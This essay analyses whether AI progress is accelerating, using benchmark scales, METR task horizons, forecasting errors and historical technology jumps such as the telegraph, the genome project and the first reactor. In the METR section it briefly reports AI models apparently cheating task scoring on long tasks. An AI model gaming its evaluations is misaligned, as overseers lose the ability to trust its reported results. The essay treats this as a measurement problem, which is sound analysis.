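Some goals don't require the slow last part. In finding the shortest route through a great many cities, the last fraction of a per cent can take an enormous amount of computing. But by 2007 researchers had a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, which is good enough for almost any purpose. An AI that designs its successors may also be able to stop at "good enough", because it can test many designs and discard the failures. A driverless taxi can't rely on this approach when carrying passengers, because a failure could injure them.

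## How the measure changes the apparent speed

Chess is one of the fields where exponential growth in computing power seems to have brought only linear gains, because researchers usually measure those gains in rating points, which are on a logarithmic scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that the same games show exponential improvement when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent.

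In the standard Elo rating system, a player 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, counting a draw as half a win. Each extra 120 points doubles the odds. Suppose a program starts 400 points behind a champion who never improves, and gains 50 points a year.

| Year | Rating compared with the champion | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 4 | −200 | 0.3 | 24% |
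| 8 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 12 | +200 | 3 | 76% |
| 16 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 20 | +600 | 32 | 97% |

Progress over the last four years looks steady when measured by rating, very fast by odds and very slow by score. Those years account for a fifth of the total gain in rating, about two thirds of the gain in odds and only 7% of the gain in score.

People don't agree on what a measure of intelligence should measure. Many researchers treat intelligence as a collection of abilities, while Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system learns new ones. Ord adds a problem that he thinks fewer people recognise. Even if everyone agreed that AI system C was more intelligent than B, and B more intelligent than A, the ranking wouldn't show how far apart they were. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 for A, B and C would fit the ranking, and so would 1, 10 and 100. If the three systems came out a year apart, in that order,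 progress would be steady on the first scale and accelerating on the second.

Switching from odds to ratings can't remove a mathematical singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But switching to a scale with a ceiling can remove one. Suppose a machine's chance of getting through an hour without a mistake starts at 90% and rises by one percentage point a month. The average time between mistakes is about 10 hours at the start, 20 hours after five months and 100 hours after nine. After ten months it is infinite, but only because the machine's reliability has reached 100%.

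### Test scores

Most published measures of AI are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. These scores have a ceiling too. A benchmark is "saturated" when the best models solve nearly all of its problems, and after that it can't measure further progress.

A simple model of a benchmark assumes that an AI system's odds of solving a problem multiply by the same factor every month, so the logarithm of the odds (the "log-odds") rises steadily. The score then rises slowly while the system fails almost every problem, quickly around 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

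FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, is a good example. On its hardest tier, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier in September 2026. The odds of a correct answer rose from 1:19 to about 41:1, a 770-fold increase. If they grew at a constant rate over those 14 months, they doubled about every six weeks, and the score would have followed this path.

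| Months after July 2025 | Score | Gain over two months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | – |
| 2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 4 | 26% | 14 points |
| 6 | 48% | 22 points |
| 8 | 70% | 23 points |
| 10 | 86% | 16 points |
| 12 | 94% | 8 points |
| 14 | 98% | 4 points |

Measured by the score, progress would appear to triple in speed by the spring of 2026 and then nearly stop, even though its speed on the log-odds scale would stay constant.

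The two scores fit the path in the table, but they would also fit a steady gain of 6.6 points a month or a single jump in August 2026. To tell whether progress sped up, we need to compare at least two periods, which requires at least three measurements.

The revision also makes the scores harder to compare. Suppose a set of 50 problems contains ten with wrong answer keys, and a model solves 39 of the 40 sound ones. It scores 78% on the original set and 97.5% once the bad problems are removed, so its odds rise 11-fold although the model hasn't improved. Near the top, a single problem can also change the odds a lot. If the revised tier had 42 problems, a score of 97.6% would mean one failure, and a second failure would halve the odds. Still, no plausible correction would raise a model's score from 5% to nearly 100%, so the two scores do show a very large improvement.

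Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, put the best score on FrontierMath as a whole at about 10% at the beginning of 2025. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives 40% for the end of that year and 94% for September 2026. The score therefore rose by 2.5 points a month in 2025 and about six points a month in 2026. The odds of a correct answer doubled about every four and a half months in 2025 and about every two months in 2026.

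So progress on this benchmark sped up on both scales. This is better evidence than the two scores for the hardest tier, but it is only three measurements from two sources, which may not have tested models in the same way. The odds could also rise quickly because many of the problems are about equally hard, so a model that learns to solve one soon solves the others.

The choice of scale can even change which test shows the fastest progress. The next table uses the changes over most of 2025 that Bengio and colleagues reported. Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions from over 100 fields, and GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level science questions.

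| Test | Change in score | Points gained | Growth in odds | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5% to 25% | 20 | 6.3-fold | 21% |
| FrontierMath | 10% to 25% | 15 | 3-fold | 17% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75% to 85% | 10 | 1.9-fold | 40% |

GPQA Diamond shows the least progress in points and odds but the most in errors removed. A company that pays for every mistake would probably care most about errors removed.

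The choice of tests adds to the impression of sudden progress. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how researchers replace each saturated test with a harder one, whose scores can't be compared with the old test's. New tests are worth writing only if current models do badly on them, so a typical graph begins in the slow part of the curve and ends soon after the fast part. A series of such graphs would look like one sudden advance after another, even if ability had risen steadily.

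### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky has long argued that a village idiot and Einstein are close together on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice and possible machines, although people picture them as opposite ends of the scale. If he is right, AI could seem to stall below human level for a long time and then pass everyone almost at once.

Suppose the full scale of ability runs from 0 to 1,000, everyone alive is between 480 and 520, and AI starts at 0 and gains ten points a year. AI spends 48 years below the least able person and then overtakes all of humanity in four. Observers who judge AI by which people it can beat see no progress for almost half a century and then a sudden burst, even though its speed on the full scale never changes.

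The history of games doesn't fit this very well. The first working chess programs date from the 1950s, and by 1967 Mac Hack had beaten a human in a tournament. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Chess programs took roughly a decade to reach the level of a weak tournament player and another 30 years to reach the top. In Go, a program beat a complete beginner in 1968, but AlphaGo didn't beat Lee Sedol, one of the best professionals, until 48 years later. Draughts programs took about four decades to get from Arthur Samuel's early efforts in the 1950s to the world title in 1994.

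The chess rating scale also makes the human range look wide. A beginner might have a rating of about 1,000, and Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2,882, almost 1,900 points higher. The best program of 2016 was only about 480 points above Carlsen's peak, even though its expected score against him at that level was 94%.

AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that people are really so close in ability, but would reconsider if the human range proved very narrow in some mental ability that matters almost everywhere. Mathematics may fit that picture better than chess does. At the beginning of 2025, the best AI could solve only a tenth of FrontierMath's problems, which take experts hours or days. Todd reports that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems and seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

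A short crossing doesn't prove that the range of human ability is narrow, because AI may have been improving faster. Developers put far more money and computing power into AI in 2025 and 2026 than anyone put into chess programs in the 1970s. To separate the two explanations, we would have to compare the time AI spent within that range with the time it spent below it, on a scale that covers both.

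### METR's task lengths

METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic's research, tries to avoid the ceiling by measuring tasks in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of them and records how long they take. An AI attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the AI's success rate and uses it to estimate the task length at which the AI should succeed in half its attempts, which it calls the 50% time horizon.

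A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. The AI usually finishes them several times faster. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists results for models up to February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (40 hours). The last column of the table shows how quickly task length must have doubled between one model and the next.

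| Model | Date | Task length | Doubling time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours | 4 months |

Measured in hours, progress is much faster at the end. Task length rose by 36 minutes between GPT-4 and o1, and by more than a day of work between the last two models. But the doubling time fell only once, around 2024, and has since stayed between three and four months.

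The individual figures are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available. The doubling time since GPT-5 was about eight months if the true figure was 5 hours, and about six weeks if it was 66. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

Trends based on many models are more reliable. METR originally found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's estimate for models after 2023 was 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, task length would grow about sevenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate. The newest figure Faisal reports, from November, is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is within the earlier interval, though near its lower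 end, so it is at most weak evidence that growth has sped up again.

A LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning unusually quickly and couldn't keep doing so once it took up a sizeable share of their computing power. METR's figures don't show a slowdown so far.

METR also tested whether task length was following a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, as it would with a growth exponent above 1. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than either that curve or a straight line. This is evidence against an explosion in that period, but AI did little of the research then.

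### Are the task lengths right?

Some of the errors in METR's figures don't affect the doubling time. Suppose the people METR hired took twice as long as an experienced employee would, because they didn't know the project. Every task length would then be twice what it should be, but the lengths would still double just as often. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR's sample of people is small and biased. These problems are serious for anyone who takes "a working week" literally, but less serious for judging whether progress is accelerating.

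Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem, because only recent models can complete long tasks. METR (2026) measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, often a sign that the AI had cheated the scoring. Either problem could make recent growth look faster than it was. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

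Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next round of results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Task length continued to grow exponentially on work that a computer can check.

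Time horizons may grow at similar rates in other fields even where their lengths are very different. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends. But METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam found slower growth in real work at OpenAI, which is a reason to doubt that the trend carries over to ordinary jobs.

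Task length has no ceiling, but Ord warns that it might not track intelligence. Like the time between mistakes, it would become infinite if an AI were perfectly reliable at tasks of the kind METR uses. That AI might still be unable to learn on the job or have an original idea, and it might need far more computing power than a better system would.

### Combined indexes

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids saturation because its tests differ widely in difficulty. Each doubling of efficiency adds about the same number of points, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth in efficiency. If the line bends upwards, efficiency is growing faster than exponentially.

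A change in the rate of progress is hard to detect from a few models because each score is uncertain. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3, with an interval from 129.9 to 138.7. Epoch estimates that recent leading models have improved by 14 points a year, so that interval spans seven or eight months of progress. Companies have also been releasing models more often, which can make progress look faster in some analyses. Epoch therefore checks its results using a version of the data in which straight lines connect each record score to the next.

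Reasonable evidence supports two increases in speed. The one Epoch found in April 2024 roughly agrees with the change in METR's task lengths. The other is the near-doubling METR found at Anthropic after October 2025.

The later increase depends partly on which models are included. thezvi notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the earlier rate. Including the company's unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

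A one-time jump and a lasting speed-up are easy to confuse over a short period. If an index normally rises ten points a year and one model adds an extra eight, the index rises 18 points that year, nearly double the usual gain. The following year, it would rise by ten again.

A combined measure can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company starts with $10 million in revenue and triples it every year, while another starts with $1 million and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and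 6.7-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate changes.

### Forecasts that were too low

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, made the largest underestimates, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

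Todd's forecasts were bolder than most. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it passed that score a year early. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the same date, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. On METR's stricter measure, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, most forecasters expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

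These results show that progress was faster than people expected, which doesn't mean it was speeding up. Suppose task length doubles steadily every four months, but a forecaster assumes it doubles every seven. After 18 months, the forecaster expects a sixfold increase, and the actual increase is almost 23-fold. A forecaster who keeps assuming seven months will be wrong by the same factor over the next 18 months, even though the growth rate hasn't changed.

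Todd mostly explains his mistakes in this way. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued. He also hadn't fully recognized that, on a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes would have made his forecasts too low even if progress had not accelerated after he made them, though Todd thinks he also gave too little weight to the possibility that it would.

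The *AI 2027* scenario describes a rapid takeoff in which AI speeds up its own development. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described. That pace is still faster than most people predicted.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. It did so in less than two years. An open problem is either solved or unsolved, so the researchers had no earlier scores to extrapolate from. Even if AI's mathematical ability had risen at a steady rate, they would have seen no solutions until it was good enough to find one.

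## How often past technologies sped up at the end

Forecasters who have no earlier scores can still look at older technologies. If those often jumped ahead of their trends or sped up at the end, a sudden finish for AI would be less surprising.

### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts has made the most thorough search for sudden jumps. Its researchers gathered around ninety suggestions from friends, strangers seeking a reward, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. They examined 38 trends, including the size of ships, the height of buildings and the strength of explosives.

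AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In one example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new device now raises it to 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, and only five have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. If the measure had instead been growing by 1% a year, the same rise would have taken 29 years, and the jump would be worth only 24.

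AI Impacts calls a jump large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if it clearly departs from an established trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that meet both criteria. Columbus's second voyage was a 1,465-year jump in the speed of messages across the Atlantic, but hardly anyone had crossed before him, and it isn't among the robust jumps. The sizes in the table come from AI Impacts (2015), a results page last updated in 2021.

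| Event | What jumped | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 100 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
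| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The figure for nuclear weapons is easy to check roughly. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, another 11 doublings. At the old pace, those would have taken around 5,600 years.

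A technology can make a jump this large on one measure and no progress on another. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

### What produced the jumps

Several of the ten cases involved a threshold. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903, but they could not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then planes were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped in a single day, although planes had been improving gradually for years. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' first plane would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it had had the range.

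The intercontinental missile is a purer case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to be far faster than any plane. Grace points out that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted the jump. A forecaster who looked only at how fast weapons had been delivered in the past would have had no warning, because that record didn't include rockets yet.

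In other cases, somebody decided to build something enormous. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its cargo holds, and it lost money for years. Grace compared it with the largest British warships, whose size had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that reached a mathematical singularity, or infinite size, in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ship sizes then stopped following the curve, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

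The record temperature for superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, rose slowly from 4 degrees above absolute zero in 1911, and physicists thought theory ruled out anything much above 30. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected ceramic that worked at about 30 degrees, and a related material passed 90 the next year. The jump began a faster period in which the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

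It seems common for a sharp change in the rate of progress to come with a jump. Fifteen of the trends had at least one such change, and in 14 of them at least one came with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, people who see AI leap ahead of its trend shouldn't assume that progress will then return to its old speed.

### How far the rate can be trusted

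Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. On average, there was about one such jump per thousand years of data. If AI were typical of these trends, the chance of a large jump on a given measure would be about 2% over 20 years.

AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the true share of trends with jumps is probably lower than the share it found. Suppose 20 of the world's 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and people suggest 38 trends that include 12 of those 20. The collection would show a rate of 32% when the true rate was 2%. AI Impacts therefore treats its figure as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

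The yearly rate understates how often jumps have happened recently. Nine of the ten happened after 1850, but the rate is averaged over the full length of the trends, some of which go back thousands of years. Better records may explain part of the apparent increase.

The frequency of large jumps also depended on what was measured. Trends in product features, such as a ship's size, averaged two large jumps each, counting those that weren't robust. All other trends averaged 0.3, and the six that tracked how well a product did its main job had none, so large jumps were rarest in the kind of measure people care about most. The two AI trends in the collection, computer chess and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more.

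But a ten-year jump is very large in a field moving as fast as AI is now. The length of task that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, so ten years of progress would be 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. If a new model could handle tasks a thousand times as long as the previous best, that would equal a little over three years of progress, and AI Impacts wouldn't count it even as a moderate jump. The study is a reasonable guide to how often technologies depart from their own past trends, but it can't rule out leaps in AI that would feel very sudden.

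### The Human Genome Project

A project with a definite end resembles the jigsaw more closely than an open-ended trend does. The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with the goal of reading the three billion or so letters of human DNA, and its planners allowed 15 years. The inventor and singularity advocate Ray Kurzweil often uses it as an example of exponential progress that looked like failure halfway through.

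By October 1998, just over halfway through its schedule, the Human Genome Project had finished about 6% of the sequence. At that rate, the rest would have taken another 125 years. Instead, the project announced a draft covering 90% in June 2000 and an essentially complete sequence in April 2003, two years early.

| Date | Share of the genome | State of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | 6% | Finished |
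| June 2000 | 90% | Draft with over 150,000 gaps |
| October 2000 | Over 25% | Finished |
| April 2003 | 92% | Finished, with under 400 gaps |
| March 2022 | 100%, except the Y chromosome | Finished |

The apparent speed depends on whether a rough draft counts. Draft coverage rose from about 10% to over 90% in roughly 15 months. Finished sequence took about four and a half years to rise from 6% to 92%, still far faster than the first eight years would have suggested.

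The work sped up because the laboratories had become much faster at sequencing, and because the measure of progress, finished sequence, had left out most of what they did before. It had little to do with the search getting smaller. The laboratories had spent much of the early period mapping the chromosomes, improving their methods and running pilot projects, none of which added much finished sequence. Full production started only in March 1999, and new machines then raised output eightfold in eight months.

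Progress then slowed sharply. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the American government institute that helped to run the project, dates the first truly complete sequence to 31 March 2022. The last 8% of the genome had taken 19 years, about 60% of the time since the project began in 1990.

No machine can read a whole chromosome at once, so researchers read short pieces and join them where the ends overlap. This fails where the same sequence repeats, a problem that *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues, 2024) compares to the blue sky in a jigsaw puzzle. For example, one stretch of about 45,000 DNA letters has hundreds of nearly identical copies. A piece a few hundred letters long could belong to almost any of them, and reading more pieces of the same length doesn't help.

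Longer pieces of DNA do help, and earlier efforts had lacked them. Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, combined two new methods. One read about 20,000 letters at a time with an error rate of 0.1%, and the other read over 100,000 at a time but less accurately. They also chose an unusual cell line whose two copies of each chromosome were almost identical, so they didn't have to tell the copies apart. Their consortium formed in 2019 and published three years later, so after a long wait for the right tools, the hardest part of the genome took a fairly small share of the time.

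Even then, Nurk and colleagues couldn't fully work out the order of the repeats in three places, so they filled those in with a model. A complete Y chromosome followed in 2023.

Finishing the human genome sequence added less to its usefulness than the last span adds to a bridge's, because biologists had already been using the draft for two decades. The new regions added 99 predicted protein-coding genes to a total of nearly 20,000, an increase of about 0.5%, though they also let researchers study parts of the chromosomes that nobody could study before.

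### The first nuclear reactor

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. In 1941 Enrico Fermi's group in New York tested a stack of graphite and uranium oxide. Each neutron in a very large stack of that design would have led to only 0.87 new ones, so any reaction would have died out. Purer materials and better designs raised the figure to 1.007 by the summer of 1942. The group, by then in Chicago, still had to build a stack large enough that neutrons escaping through its sides wouldn't stop the reaction.

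Enrico Fermi's team started stacking Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, in mid-November 1942 and worked in shifts around the clock. On 2 December the pile, by then 57 layers high, sustained the first man-made nuclear chain reaction.

This was a threshold combined with a feedback loop, and the change in kind was as sharp as Yudkowsky's example suggests, but it didn't surprise Fermi. If each neutron leads on average to k more, and k is below 1, one neutron from outside eventually produces a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting itself. Suppose each new layer raises k by 0.01.

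| k | Total neutrons for each one added | One divided by that total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | No limit | 0 |

The number of neutrons rises sharply over the last few layers, but the last column falls in a straight line. Fermi's group measured the neutrons as the pile grew and used a similar calculation to predict which layer would make it critical. They could do this because they had a good theory and knew exactly where the threshold was. Nobody has a comparable theory of general intelligence or knows where its threshold is.

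The reactor also shows that crossing a threshold needn't have large effects at once. The number of neutrons in the first pile doubled only about every two minutes, and Fermi stopped the reaction at half a watt, too little to light a torch bulb properly. The first large reactor started in September 1944, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Even with a wartime government paying for everything, getting from the threshold to the weapon took more than two and a half years.

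### The world economy

The longest record of progress speeding up is economic. The next table uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of total world output.

| Period | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.15% | 460 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | 220 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.9% | 75 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 38 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
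| 1973–2003 | 3.2% | 22 years |

Apart from the decades of the world wars and the Depression, growth was faster in each period up to 1973 than in the one before. Kremer explained this in a 1993 paper as a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas and better technology supports more people. He assumed that everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, that ideas spread to everybody and that, for most of history, better technology increased the population rather than income per person. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the population should have taken half as long as the last.

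In the figures Kremer used, the doublings of world population after the year 1000 took roughly 600, 240, 105 and 40 years. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the largest region (Europe, Asia and Africa combined) had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This fits his theory that technology advances faster in larger populations, although the regions also differed in their crops, animals and climates.

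In a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the curve of world population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was about 8.3 billion. Population growth had peaked in the 1960s at about 2% a year and has since fallen by more than half. Long before the world ran out of ideas or room, people began having fewer children as they became richer, so extra output stopped producing extra inventors.

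The economist Robin Hanson's 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same history as long periods of steady growth separated by abrupt changes, rather than as one accelerating curve. The economy doubled about every quarter of a million years while people hunted and gathered, every 900 years or so once they farmed, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. If another change were as large as either of those two, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought his figures were only weak evidence for such a change, which is reasonable because he had only two past examples.

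The slowdown after 1973 is a problem for anyone who extends Kremer's curve, but less of one for Hanson, who expects growth within a period to be roughly steady. Kremer's account also implies more warning, because growth speeds up visibly for a long time before it becomes extreme, whereas under Hanson's an economist could watch a steady trend for centuries and learn nothing about when it would break.

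The early data are too poor to decide between them. Estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BC range from one million to ten million, and estimates for the year 1 range from about 170 million to 400 million. Depending on which estimates are right, the population took an average of about 1,200 to 2,400 years to double between those dates. Over the next thousand years, it may have doubled or fallen by a third.

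Estimates of early output are even less certain. Hanson relied on figures from the economist Bradford DeLong, who inferred incomes in the distant past partly from population growth by assuming the two were linked. A curve that fits these figures well may partly be fitting that assumption. Ben Garfinkel argued in a 2020 essay that the figures can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly over a long period or stayed slow until one big change around the Industrial Revolution. I think he is right about the period before 1500. There is much better evidence that growth accelerated between 1500 and 1973.

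### Technologies that do their own research

The ten jumps give a rough starting probability, and the genome and the reactor show that a slow project can finish quickly. However, none of the 38 trends involved a technology that did most of the research on its own replacement. For example, engineers designed the *Great Eastern* themselves, using what they had learned from earlier ships.

The world economy is the closest historical parallel to AI speeding up its own progress. Growth supported more people, who came up with more ideas, which led to more growth, and the economy sped up for centuries while this loop held. AI could restore the broken link between growth and the number of researchers, since a company can turn revenue into chips and more AI researchers within a year or two, while raising a human researcher takes about twenty years. Whether growth would then accelerate again depends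 on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which can't be worked out for AI from the history of ships, explosives or farming.
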